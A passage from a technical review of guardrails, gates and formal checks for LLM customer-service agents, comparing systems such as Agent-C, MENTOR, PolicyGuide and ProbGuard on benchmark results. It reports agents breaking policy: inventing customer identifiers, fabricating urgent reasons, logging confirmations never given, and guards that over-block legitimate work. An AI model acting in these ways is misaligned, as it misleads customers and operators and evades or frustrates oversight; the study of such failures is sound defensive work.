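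The paper's main result is that conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The starting figures match an average over all 199 tasks, ordinary and adversarial, so they depend on how many adversarial tasks the researchers wrote. Separate figures for the two kinds of task are more useful. Claude conformed in 93 percent of the ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones.

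Utility rose by 1.5 to 4.8 points in Kamath and colleagues' experiment, whereas Concordat's effect on task success was unclear, partly because the two experiments score tasks differently. Kamath and colleagues give no credit for a task that the agent completed by breaking a rule, so agents without a guardrail lose credit that *τ-bench*'s own reward would have given them.

The researchers also compared Agent-C with two earlier guardrails, using open models. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes rules that each have a triggering event, conditions to test, and a response. For example, a rule might require the user's confirmation for a payment above some limit. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to judge text against a policy written in English and explain any violation. In the comparison, both guardrails rejected the calls they judged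 to be violations. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on the ordinary tasks.

| Guardrail | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

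DynaGuard rejected so many calls that the retail agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no guardrail. With a smaller model, it also let an agent cancel another customer's reservation. AgentSpec did better and slightly beat Agent-C on airline utility. According to Kamath and colleagues, its main weakness is that its rules can't refer to the state of the tools. In one adversarial task, the agent under AgentSpec correctly identified a customer and then opened someone else's order. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules for this test themselves, so a team with more experience of that language might have got better results.

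### What "100 percent" is relative to

Agent-C's proof shows that if the trace so far can satisfy the written rules, it still can after any call the system allows. The proof does not establish that those rules match the airline's or shop's policy.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a set of retail rules, and Qwen3-8B scored 100 percent conformance and 42.1 percent utility with both these and the hand-written rules. But the generated rule printed in the appendix, for opening a customer's profile, requires only that the agent has found some customer by email. The hand-written rule also requires the profile to belong to that customer. Under the generated rule, an agent could identify one customer, open another's profile, and still conform. This difference evidently didn't affect the scores on the ordinary retail tasks.

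The customer's yes is a more serious gap. Agent-C's trace contains only tool calls, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool named "action_confirmed", which the agent calls to record that the customer has approved an action. The printed rule for cancelling an order requires an earlier call to this tool with the right action and order number. It doesn't compare that call with anything the customer wrote. In the second booking conversation, an agent that takes "just do it" for permission could call "action_confirmed", then make the change, and a rule of this form would be satisfied. Concordat's keyword test is crude, but at least it reads the customer's own message. (The tool may distort the comparison in the other direction as well. An agent that got a real yes but never recorded it would break the rule, which could account for some of the low scores without a guardrail.)

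Two newer systems do not rely on the agent's own account. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, and each confirmation covers one attempted change. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to the exact proposal the customer saw, and the confirmation can also be used only once.

A gate also depends on the records it reads. Agent-C's proof assumes that those records are correct and that no other process changes them before the agent acts. If a warehouse system marked an order as delivered just after Agent-C had read its status as pending, the agent could cancel the order even though the policy no longer allowed it.

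Finally, every route to the database has to pass through the gate. Concordat uses *τ-bench*'s own labels to sort the airline's tools into those that read and those that write, so a writing tool mislabeled as a reading tool would be available at all times. Tools that can do almost anything, such as a command line, are especially hard to classify. Sankar and colleagues block any tool whose effects their system can't describe. This is safe, but such caution can also keep agents from doing legitimate tasks. When they gave agents permission to read but not to write on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

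One can estimate how much these gaps matter by scoring a gated agent with something other than the gate's own rules. Yu, Kim and Choi had a language model compile the policies of *τ²-Bench* into rules for their gate, then counted violations with a separate encoding of the policy. With the gate, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 percent (234 of 353) to 2.6 percent (3 of 116) on the airline tasks, and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on the retail tasks. The airline agent's rate without the gate depends heavily on how the yes rule is read, and is 36.8 percent instead of 66.3 if one yes may cover a batch of changes.

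Sankar and colleagues similarly found that some violations remained with a gate in place. On *τ²-Bench*, their five models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the gate and none with it. A language model that judged the conversations against the full English policy flagged 9.7 percent of them without the gate and 5.6 percent with it. Task success fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent with the gate. The judge makes mistakes, so the real violation rate may differ from 5.6 percent. But Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, so we would expect some violations of the rest.

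### Grammar-constrained decoding

A related technique, grammar-constrained decoding, restricts the model one token at a time. The developer supplies a grammar that precisely describes every valid output. Before the model picks each token, software assigns zero probability to any token that can't lead to a valid output. A model restricted this way can't write a malformed tool call. Agent-C uses such a grammar with open-weight models to keep each call in the form of a tool name followed by named arguments.

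A fixed grammar can't enforce the yes rule, because it describes only the text of one reply. The call that moves booking 123 to March 7 is the same string in both booking conversations, so a grammar that accepts it after "Yes, go ahead" also accepts it after "just do it".

The scaffold could use a different grammar for each turn, leaving out the update tool unless the customer has said yes. This would enforce the order, but a state machine outside the grammar would have to track the conversation. Sikaroudi describes withholding tools as a coarse form of this idea that works with any provider. If a provider allows custom grammars, the scaffold could restrict the model further. For example, after the customer says yes to March 7, it could supply a grammar in which the only valid change is moving booking 123 to March 7.

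### What stays unchecked in free text

All of these gates control tool calls, but none checks the agent's messages to the customer. Suppose the agent tells the customer that rebooking costs $15, the customer says yes, and the agent makes the change, which costs $50. The gate allows the call because the customer said yes first and the booking and date are correct.

Some rules can't be enforced by restricting tool calls because an agent can break them without calling a tool. *τ-bench*'s retail policy forbids the agent to make up information or give subjective recommendations, and an agent can do either just by writing a sentence. Yu, Kim and Choi exclude rules about what an agent may say from their system's scope. When they tested the system against prompt injection, one of the attacks that still succeeded had a goal the agent could achieve through its written output alone.

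Developers can enforce some rules about what an agent says through controls on its tools. Once an agent has read another customer's order, a gate on tool calls can't stop it from repeating the details. Blocking the lookup until the right customer has identified herself keeps those details out of the conversation. Similarly, the scaffold can show the fee and date from the proposed call on a confirmation button, so the customer doesn't have to rely on the agent to state them. Other rules require a checker that reads the messages, such as the model DynaGuard, and developers have to accept that it will sometimes be wrong.

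## Guiding the model after a blocked action

Suppose a gate refuses the booking change after the customer writes "just do it", so booking 123 stays on March 5. Ideally, the agent restates the new date and the $50 fee and asks again. But it may instead repeat the same call, give up and transfer the customer to a human, or try another forbidden route, such as cancelling the booking and making a new one if the gate covers only the update tool.

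Studies disagree about how well agents recover from a blocked action. In one experiment, agents with a verifier completed almost no tasks without breaking a rule. In others, blocking forbidden calls raised task success by more than ten percentage points.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, count successes with and without violations separately. For conversation i, Rewardᵢ is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise, and Violationᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule. Over n conversations, the safe success rate is

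SSR = (1/n) Σ Rewardᵢ · (1 − Violationᵢ).

Both of the airline's example conversations end with the right booking, so their success rate is 100 percent, but their safe success rate is 50 percent because the agent in the second conversation never got the customer's confirmation.

The experiment used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from *τ-bench* and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model ran every task three times in each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 conversations. The first design was a plain tool-calling agent that ran every call it wrote. In the second, "Triad", the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that could reject an action and give a reason. The third, "Triad-Safety", added the policy's rules to the verifier's prompt. In both Triad designs, the scaffold ran the agent's last proposal anyway after three rejections in a row.

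Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of non-conforming actions, but that the safe success rate stayed below 5 percent in all but one of the twelve combinations of model, domain and design.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
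| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and overall success hardly changed with one, so these results don't show that blocking caused the tasks to fail. The clear drawback was extra computation, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

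Safe success was so low largely because the models invented identifiers. In one retail conversation, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent still received the full reward. Invented identifiers were by far the most common violation for GPT-OSS-20B in retail. But the verifier had instructions to approve every tool that searches for a user, including these lookups. The 94 percent figure presumably excludes them. Sah and colleagues describe that figure as a share of actions in some places and of conversations in others.

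They also measured recovery, the share of conversations with at least one intervention that still ended in success, whether safe or not. The reported rates range from nearly zero in retail to 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B on the airline tasks. The retail figure for GPT-OSS-20B is based on only three cases.

The 21 percent also looks less bad compared with the models' usual performance. In the two designs with a verifier, conversations succeeded 21.3 percent of the time when they had no rejections or tool errors, 18.7 percent when they had only rejections, and 7.7 percent when they had both a rejection and a tool error. Harder tasks may lead to more rejections, so blocking may not have caused even these gaps.

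The agents rarely got stuck in a run of rejections. Fewer than 5 percent of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. Only 28 of 1,980 conversations reached three in a row, and just one of those succeeded. The verifier had returned the same reason each time, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

In one successful recovery, a useful rejection guided the agent's next step. A customer claimed to have booked a basic economy ticket ten hours earlier and wanted a refund, but the record showed the booking was more than 24 hours old. The verifier rejected the cancellation, explained why, and said the agent should suggest a transfer to a human. The agent explained the policy, kept to it when the customer insisted, and made the transfer.

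Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential single-study finding in their review, but they give it the lowest certainty rating because nobody has replicated the figures. They attribute it to blocked agents looking for other unsafe routes. The experiment gives little support for this, since the "John Doe" agent had no verifier and violations were just as common without one. They also hypothesize that if models rarely see refusals in training, a block puts them in an unfamiliar conversation where each mistake makes the next more likely. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes could then grow with T² instead of T. No study in their review tests this hypothesis.

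The Verifier Tax shows that small agents did not conform even when they checked their own actions. It doesn't show how a stronger model would respond to a correct block, or to a block with better advice.

### How MENTOR finds the next permitted step

MENTOR (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) blocks forbidden calls and tells the agent what to do instead. In the paper's example, an employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago. The company's manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

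Before any conversation, the system prepares the manual in three steps:

1. A language model translates the manual into LTLf formulas and constraints on arguments. A second model writes test traces and labels each one as conforming or not. A program compares these labels with the formulas' verdicts and sends disagreements back. The translator can contest a label, and a third model settles disputes that remain. The loop stops when everything agrees or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds.
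2. A program turns the formulas into a game on a finite graph. At some positions the agent picks a tool, and at others the environment picks the result. Each position records what the rest of the conversation must still satisfy. The agent loses if no conforming continuation exists, and wins by calling "done" when no obligation is outstanding.
3. At each of the agent's positions, the program marks the tools that are unsafe and those that make progress. A tool is unsafe if calling it breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable. It makes progress if it brings an outstanding obligation closer to completion. The agent may also use any safe tool that makes no progress.

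The game matters because the agent doesn't control whether the distance is 300 or 700 kilometres, or whether a booking succeeds. The markings have to account for both possibilities in each case.

During a task, a labelling model turns the employee's request into an event that records the route, the wish for business class and the absence of an urgent reason. It also assigns fixed labels to tool results written in free text. From then on, ordinary code and the constraint solver Z3 decide what to allow. One possible run goes as follows:

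| Agent's call | Decision | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Book a train | Blocked, because the agent hasn't checked the distance | Check the distance |
| Check the distance (700 km) | Allowed | Make the booking, which is still outstanding |
| Done | Blocked, because the trip isn't booked | Make the booking |
| Book a business-class flight | Blocked, because there is no urgent reason | Book the same flight in economy |
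| Book an economy flight | Allowed, and the airline confirms it | None |
| Done | Allowed | None |

The advice about economy class comes from Z3, because the game's markings cover only tools, not their arguments. Z3 treats the travel class as an unknown and searches for a value that satisfies the manual's constraint, given what has happened so far.

MENTOR can deliver its advice in two ways. With any model, it can add text to the tool result that quotes the violated rule and gives a complete call to make next. With an open model, it can also change the probabilities of the next token while the model writes a tool call. If p is a token's original probability, its new weight is

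- 0, if the token can only lead to an unsafe call
- p + ηb, if it continues a call that makes progress
- p, otherwise

after which the system rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and rises by 1 each time the agent passes over the recommended call. Suppose one token has an original probability of 10 percent and nothing else changes. Its probability rises to 0.6/1.5, or 40 percent, then to 55 percent at the next step and 64 percent at the one after. The system still checks the finished call, because arguments that are acceptable separately can break a rule in combination.

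Even so, MENTOR doesn't guarantee that the agent fulfils its obligations. In the main tests, agents could make up to 40 calls, but the system stopped blocking "done" after 25. An agent that had ignored the advice until then could end the task with the trip unbooked.

A more serious limitation for the airline is that MENTOR acts only on tool calls. Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for settings where the agent has to talk to people. In its current form, MENTOR couldn't prompt an agent to ask the customer for confirmation.

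### What MENTOR achieved, and where it failed

The tests covered eight domains from three benchmarks. Four came from MANTRA, which the same researchers built, and two of those adapt *τ²-Bench*'s retail and airline policies. The others came from AgentOrca and *SOP-Bench*. The table gives the average share of MANTRA runs that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed in line with the manual.

| Domain | No guard | AgentSpec | DynaGuard | MENTOR, text | MENTOR, text and tokens |
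|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 71% | 34% | 80% | 70% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 54% | 47% | 78% | 68% |
| Retail | 31% | 47% | 31% | 53% | 57% |
| Airline | 46% | 51% | 37% | 75% | 70% |

MENTOR also made closed models more consistent. The estimated chance that five runs of an airline task would all succeed rose from 34 to 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 55 to 64 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. On retail tasks, Haiku improved only slightly, from 23 to 26 percent. On AgentOrca's banking tasks, the same measure rose from 0 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller than either model in The Verifier Tax.

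Agents sometimes failed to recover when the other guards blocked an action without giving them a next step. On a short flight with no urgent reason for business class, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 runs the agent never booked anything. DynaGuard blocked one agent's calls 50 times in a row, including harmless lookups, because its model wrongly treated every action as needing the user's confirmation.

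Some feedback encouraged a new violation. The booking tool's error message listed an urgent business need as a requirement for business class, and unguarded agents often invented one. MENTOR avoids this by instructing the agent to book economy.

On MANTRA, Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated blocked calls despite text advice. Changing its token probabilities raised its chance of five successful runs from 5–21 percent to 30–57 percent, depending on the domain. For stronger models, text advice alone usually worked better.

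The results also depend heavily on the models that translate and label. When Claude Sonnet rather than Claude Opus 5 wrote the Operations specification, the chance of three successful runs with Qwen3 fell from 64 to 34 percent. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, the same measure was about 80 percent when GPT-4.1 did the labelling. Most open models labelled so poorly that it fell to between 2 and 9 percent, so advice based on wrong labels can be worse than no advice.

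Anand and colleagues wrote the specifications with a Claude subscription that cost $100 a month, but don't report the cost per manual. Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost 0.3 to 1.2 cents per task. A company would also have to pay someone to review the specification.

Two problems make the size of the gains uncertain. Unguarded Qwen3's chance of five successful runs on the Operations tasks is 45 percent in the main results but 28 percent in a comparison of labellers. *SOP-Bench*'s evaluator also doesn't check the arguments of tool calls, so the researchers left the benchmark out of their main results. In 68 percent of the patient-intake runs counted as successful for unguarded Qwen3, the agent registered the patient with details that didn't match what it had looked up. None of the successful runs with MENTOR's text advice had this problem.

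### Advice before a violation

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) studied agents that talk to customers. A language model first turns the policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a separate verifier model finds the agent's place in the graph and gives it the next required step. This advice can therefore arrive before the agent attempts anything forbidden.

In tests on *τ²-Bench* with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, PolicyGuide raised the estimated chance that four runs of a task would all succeed from 46 to 62 percent for airline tasks and from 19 to 61 percent for telecom tasks. The increase for retail tasks, from 60 to 61 percent, was not statistically significant.

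Telecom gained most because its support agents must diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and then check the result. The agent may never call a tool that changes anything, so a gate on such calls has nothing to check. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee a valid procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first violation. Their own verifier doesn't meet this condition because the agent can take several actions between customer messages.

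They also measured something very close to safe success on the telecom tasks. Two of the researchers independently worked out the required order of steps, then settled their differences. A run counted only if its outcome was right and it passed every check on the procedure. The share of runs that met both conditions rose from 17.5 percent without guidance to 56.2 percent with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only calls that change records, reached 13.1 percent, even though it also tells the agent how to correct a blocked call.

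Giving the agent the graph in its prompt helped much less than using the full system. On 40 telecom tasks, the chance of four successful runs was 25 percent without help, 32.5 percent with the graph in the prompt, 35 percent with a verifier that had only the original policy text, and 67.5 percent with the full system. Much of the gain therefore came from combining the graph with a separate verifier that tracked the agent's place in it.

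PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation and guides the agent without strictly enforcing the policy. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the agent immediately repeats the blocked call, the change goes through. In an audit of 18 failed runs, 10 failed because the verifier's guidance directed the agent to transfer the customer to a human too early.

### Better results from blocking alone

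Reddy, Challaram and Basu found in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that a gate can raise task success without suggesting a complete next call. Their four short programs check an airline agent's proposed changes against the database, for example to see whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. When a program blocks a change, it returns a reason, and the agent can try something else.

On the 50 airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the success rate of gpt-4o-mini rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. Repeating the experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. For the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment.

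The gates helped because the airline's tools accept forbidden changes without an error. If the agent cancels a booking against policy, the final database is wrong and the task fails. Blocking the call gives the agent a chance to complete the task correctly. On tasks where a gate blocked something, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes, a similar set of gates produced no gain.

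Most of the benefit came from the cancellation rule, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. The baggage rule was right in only 2 of 42 blocks, judging by the benchmark's reference solutions. Even a correct block didn't always lead to success. In one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, and all five runs failed.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. They also point out that their experiment can't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the reason given with it.

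### Why the studies disagree about the cost

Average success on airline tasks allows a rough comparison. The studies used different versions of the tasks, and MENTOR's had no customer, so only the change within each row is very informative.

| System | Agent | What judges the call | What the agent receives | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triad-Safety | GPT-OSS-20B | The same model | A reason | 22.7% | 23.3% |
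| Reddy and colleagues' gates | gpt-4o-mini | Code | A reason | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| ToolGuard, as tested by Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Code | A refusal | 64.0% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuide | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | The next required step | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| MENTOR, text | GPT-5.4 mini | Code, using a model's labels | A complete call to make next | 47% | 65% |

Small models may explain some of the poor results in The Verifier Tax, but not all of them. Reddy and colleagues' agent also started from a low success rate and gained 12 points, and Llama 3.1 improved greatly on AgentOrca with MENTOR. The verifier in The Verifier Tax, which was just as small and was told to approve the invented lookups, seems at least as likely a cause.

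The effect on task success also depends on the rules, because a block can raise success only if it prevents a change that would have made the task fail. Forbidden cancellations make tasks fail, but a booking change made without the user's confirmation often leaves the database exactly as the benchmark expects. This helps explain why Concordat's effect on success was unclear, while Agent-C, with its stricter scoring, showed small gains. Rules that block legitimate calls lower success, which may have happened with ToolGuard. It prevented more forbidden outcomes, but success on tasks that required a permitted change fell from 43 to 21 percent.

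The evidence that better feedback helps is good but not conclusive. In one of Anand and colleagues' comparisons, the same translation loop generated the rules for both AgentSpec and MENTOR. On 43 Operations tasks, Qwen3's chance of five successful runs was 28 percent with no guard, 19 percent with AgentSpec and 58 percent with MENTOR. But the two rule languages can express different things, so the feedback may not account for the whole difference. A cleaner experiment would keep the model and the rules fixed and give blocked agents only a refusal, a reason, or a specific next step.

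Until someone runs that experiment, the airline's safest choice is a refusal that instructs the agent to restate the move to March 7 and the $50 fee, then ask the customer to confirm. If the message is only "confirmation missing", the agent could respond by recording a confirmation the customer never gave, much as other agents made up urgent reasons for business class.

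## What can be established before deployment

Before deploying a customer-service agent, an airline can prove properties of the scaffold, estimate a violation rate from test conversations, or learn a probabilistic model of the agent from past conversations. A proof holds for every conversation, but only for properties that the scaffold controls. Estimates and learned models also cover the language model's own behaviour, though they apply only to customers and model versions like those in the data.

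### Proving properties of the scaffold

Engineers model-check the scaffold without assuming anything about the language model. They describe the system as a state machine in which the model can write any text or tool call at any point, and the customer can write anything. If a property holds on every path through this state machine, it holds whatever the model writes.

For the yes rule, take the monitor's four states, "chatting", "confirmed", "ended" and "violated". The program begins with a set R₀ that contains only "chatting", then repeatedly adds every state that one step can reach:

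Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ {t : some state in Rᵢ has a step to t}

It stops when a round adds nothing new.

| Round | No gate | Gate that refuses changes in "chatting" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | chatting | chatting |
| 1 | adds confirmed, ended, violated | adds confirmed, ended |
| 2 | adds nothing | adds nothing |

Without the gate, the program finds "violated" and prints the shortest path to it, in which the customer asks for a change and the model calls the update tool. The model may never do this, but the scaffold doesn't prevent it. With the gate, a refused call leaves the machine in "chatting", and the search finds only three reachable states, none of them "violated". A longer conversation only revisits those states, so the result covers conversations of any length. As before, it holds only if the labels are correct and there is no other route to the database.

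The airline's other rule, that the agent must make or refuse every requested change, can be broken with or without the gate. The program finds a path where the customer asks for a change, the agent writes "One moment, please", and the conversation ends. The gate can't prevent this because the agent makes no forbidden call for it to block. If the scaffold hands every open request to a human when the chat ends, the rule holds with any model, provided the airline counts the handoff as an answer.

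A person could do this three-state search by hand, but a program becomes useful when the scaffold gains more features. Suppose the scaffold resends a call to the update tool whenever the airline's server times out. The customer says yes, the agent calls the tool, and the call times out. The customer then writes "wait, what about my bags?", and the scaffold resends the old call without passing it through the gate. The language model didn't cause this error, and few test conversations would include a timeout at that moment. A model checker would find this path because it tries every order of events.

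The proof applies to the engineers' description of the scaffold, and the real code may differ from it. For example, Concordat, Sikaroudi's library for withholding tools, gives each agent a budget of tokens and tool calls, and an agent that hands work to another agent gives up part of its budget. Version 0.0.3 let agents hand over negative amounts, which increased their own budgets. A description that allowed only non-negative amounts would have passed every check despite the bug in the code. The next version fixed the bug.

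### Tools for checking scaffolds

AgentVerify, a 2026 system, also places the language model inside a finite-state machine and assumes it may output anything. It has separate temporal rules for memory, tool calls, add-on skills and human approval. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and rated 12 of them, including AgentVerify, at high risk of bias. They gave this rating to preprints and early-stage work with thin evaluations or unquantified claims.

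They also classify AgentVerify as a check before execution, but its published experiment used finished traces from a small set of invented scenarios. The experiment measured how well AgentVerify finds violations in those traces. It did not test whether AgentVerify can prove that a scaffold prevents violations. The search for the yes rule shows that the basic idea doesn't depend on this experiment, but AgentVerify provides little evidence that the idea works on large systems.

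AgentProof, another system in the review, extracts the graph of possible steps from workflows written in four common frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. It then checks the graph for structural defects and violations of temporal rules. According to Dantas and colleagues, 27 percent of 18 workflows had structural defects and 55 percent failed a rule that requires human approval. Checking a graph of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. Eighteen workflows are too few to show how common these faults are, but a developer can evidently find a missing approval step without running the model.

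Such checks can work for some properties of agents that choose their steps as they go. The airline's gated scaffold has three states however freely the agent plans, so the proof covers plans that nobody has foreseen. Dantas and colleagues conclude that the checks don't suit these agents, because the checks need a finite graph fixed in advance, but this is true only of properties that depend on which steps the agent chooses.

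The number of combined states is a more serious obstacle. Ten agents with three states each have up to 59,049 combined states, and twenty have up to about 3.5 billion. Dantas and colleagues note that checking several agents together is PSPACE-complete, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They also report that the systems in their review have verified only plans of 5 to 30 actions.

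### Avoiding deadlock between agents

An airline that divides the work among several agents also risks a deadlock, where each participant waits for a message from another and none can continue. To prevent this, ZipperGen derives each participant's local program from a message sequence chart of the whole workflow, much as projection does for session types. The developer writes the chart, which has a line for each participant and an arrow for each message. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) proves that the local programs are deadlock-free for every well-typed workflow, and the proof assistant Lean has checked this result.

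The local programs also exchange control messages that don't appear in the workflow, much like the "hold" message that the airline had to add by hand for its human approver. Another theorem shows that complete runs of the local programs match complete runs of the workflow once the control messages are removed. The machine-checked version assumes that ordinary messages never use the data type reserved for control messages, though deadlock freedom doesn't depend on this assumption.

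The matching theorem covers only runs that finish. If the agent keeps proposing a change and the customer keeps asking about bags, the programs never deadlock but may never finish.

Sikaroudi notes that ZipperGen treats a call to a language model as an opaque step whose output the program parses afterwards. If the workflow allows a booking change only in the branch after a yes, every completed run follows that order. But if a language model classifies the customer's reply as a yes or no, one error can send every participant down the same wrong branch.

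### Checking changes to an agent

Companies also modify agents after someone has approved them. In Concordat, a developer can do this by writing a subclass, which inherits the parent agent's tools and adds more. Sikaroudi's example is "FastRefundAgent", a subclass of the refund agent that adds an "instant_refund" tool, which would skip the identity check and the human approval. Concordat rejects this subclass when the program defines it, before any conversation starts.

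The check explores pairs (q, K). Here q is the subclass's current state, and K is the set of states the parent could be in after the same actions, leaving out any that only the subclass has. Both start in "start", and the rules are:

- If the parent has the action too, the program updates K from the parent's transition table. If K becomes empty, the parent forbids the action and the check fails.
- If only the subclass has the action, K stays the same.
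- Whenever the subclass enters a state that the parent also has, that state must be in K.

After "instant_refund", the subclass is in "refunded" but K still contains only "start", so the check fails. A subclass that records a reason between the identity check and the refund proposal would pass, because K stays at "verified" during the extra step and the parent allows a proposal from there. The check also requires the subclass to add no final states and to leave every human decision with a human.

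But the check tracks only the agent's states and ignores what its tools do. Suppose a developer adds a tool called "quick_rebook" to the airline agent, which changes a booking in "chatting" and leaves the agent in "chatting". This subclass is safe by Sikaroudi's definition, because the parent has no such action and K still contains "chatting". Yet the agent can now change bookings without the user's confirmation. The airline would need another rule, such as treating every new tool that writes to the database as a booking change.

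### Estimating a violation rate

To find out how often the model would attempt a forbidden call or tell a customer the wrong fee, the airline has to run the agent. If each test conversation breaks the rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no violations in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

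p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 test conversations without a violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 1 percent. An airline with 10,000 similar conversations a day could therefore have about 100 violations a day. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, the airline would need about 3,000 test conversations without a violation. A single violation among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

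The formula requires independent conversations. Running 50 tasks six times each produces 300 conversations, but if the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, they count as only 50 independent ones, and the bound rises to 5.8 percent.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of compliance if the developer repeated the test until the agent passed. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 1 percent of conversations, and the developer keeps making ineffective changes to the prompt and rerunning a 300-conversation test until no violations appear. Each attempt has about a 5 percent chance of passing, so ten attempts have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one pass. The developer should finish making changes before running the final test on new conversations.

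Rates per turn can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. If an agent conforms in 99 percent of turns and the turns are independent, the chance that it conforms throughout a 20-turn conversation is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82 percent. To reach 99 percent for the whole conversation, it would have to conform in about 99.95 percent of turns. Like labelling errors, though, real violations probably cluster in some conversations. With the same 1 percent rate per turn, 99 percent of conversations could conform if all the violations fell in the same few conversations, but only 80 percent if no conversation had more than one. The airline should therefore measure whole conversations instead of multiplying rates per turn.

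### When customers and models change

The upper bound also depends on how the test customers behave. The ungated agent in Sikaroudi's experiment broke the yes rule only when customers pushed back, and then in about a quarter of task-runs. If those rates held at a real airline where 1 percent of customers pushed back, about 0.25 percent of conversations would contain a violation, and a test of 300 conversations would contain no violations almost half the time. If customers then learned that "just do it" saves time and 20 percent of them started writing it, the violation rate would rise to 5 percent with no change to the agent.

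The average violation rate is a poor guide to how well a model will follow rules that people benefit from breaking, such as limits on refunds. If a trick works in 1 percent of attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also adapt quickly.

A new version of the model also makes the old estimate unreliable, because the test measured a different system. Nandi and colleagues' results show that a newer model can do worse. The airline can use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, but it still has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the tools. The proof about the gate still holds after a model update because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model.

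### Learning a model of the agent

*ProbGuard* (2025) models an agent's behaviour as a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The states are simplified descriptions of the agent's situation, and the probabilities come from recorded runs. The chain shows which situations lead to violations, information that a single violation rate doesn't provide. The system also uses the chain to calculate how likely a violation is and can intervene before one happens.

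Suppose the airline's records show that, after a customer pushes back, the agent changes the booking 25 percent of the time, asks again 60 percent of the time, and transfers the customer to a human otherwise. Each time the agent asks, the customer pushes back 20 percent of the time and says yes otherwise. Let a be the probability of an eventual violation when the agent has just asked, and b the probability when the customer has just pushed back. Then

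a = 0.20b and b = 0.25 + 0.60a,

so a is about 6 percent and b about 28 percent. If the airline set the warning level at 20 percent, the system would react as soon as the customer pushed back, before the agent had written a tool call.

ProbGuard's experiments covered household agents and self-driving cars, not customer service. Dantas and colleagues report that it reduced unsafe behaviour in household agents by 65.37 percent while the agents completed 80.4 percent of their tasks. In driving, it gave no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, though a typical warning may have come much closer to the violation.

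About a third of the household agents' unsafe behaviour remained. That would be a poor result for the yes rule, which a gate can enforce completely, but a similar reduction could be useful for problems a gate can't detect, such as an agent that becomes careless about fees late in a conversation.

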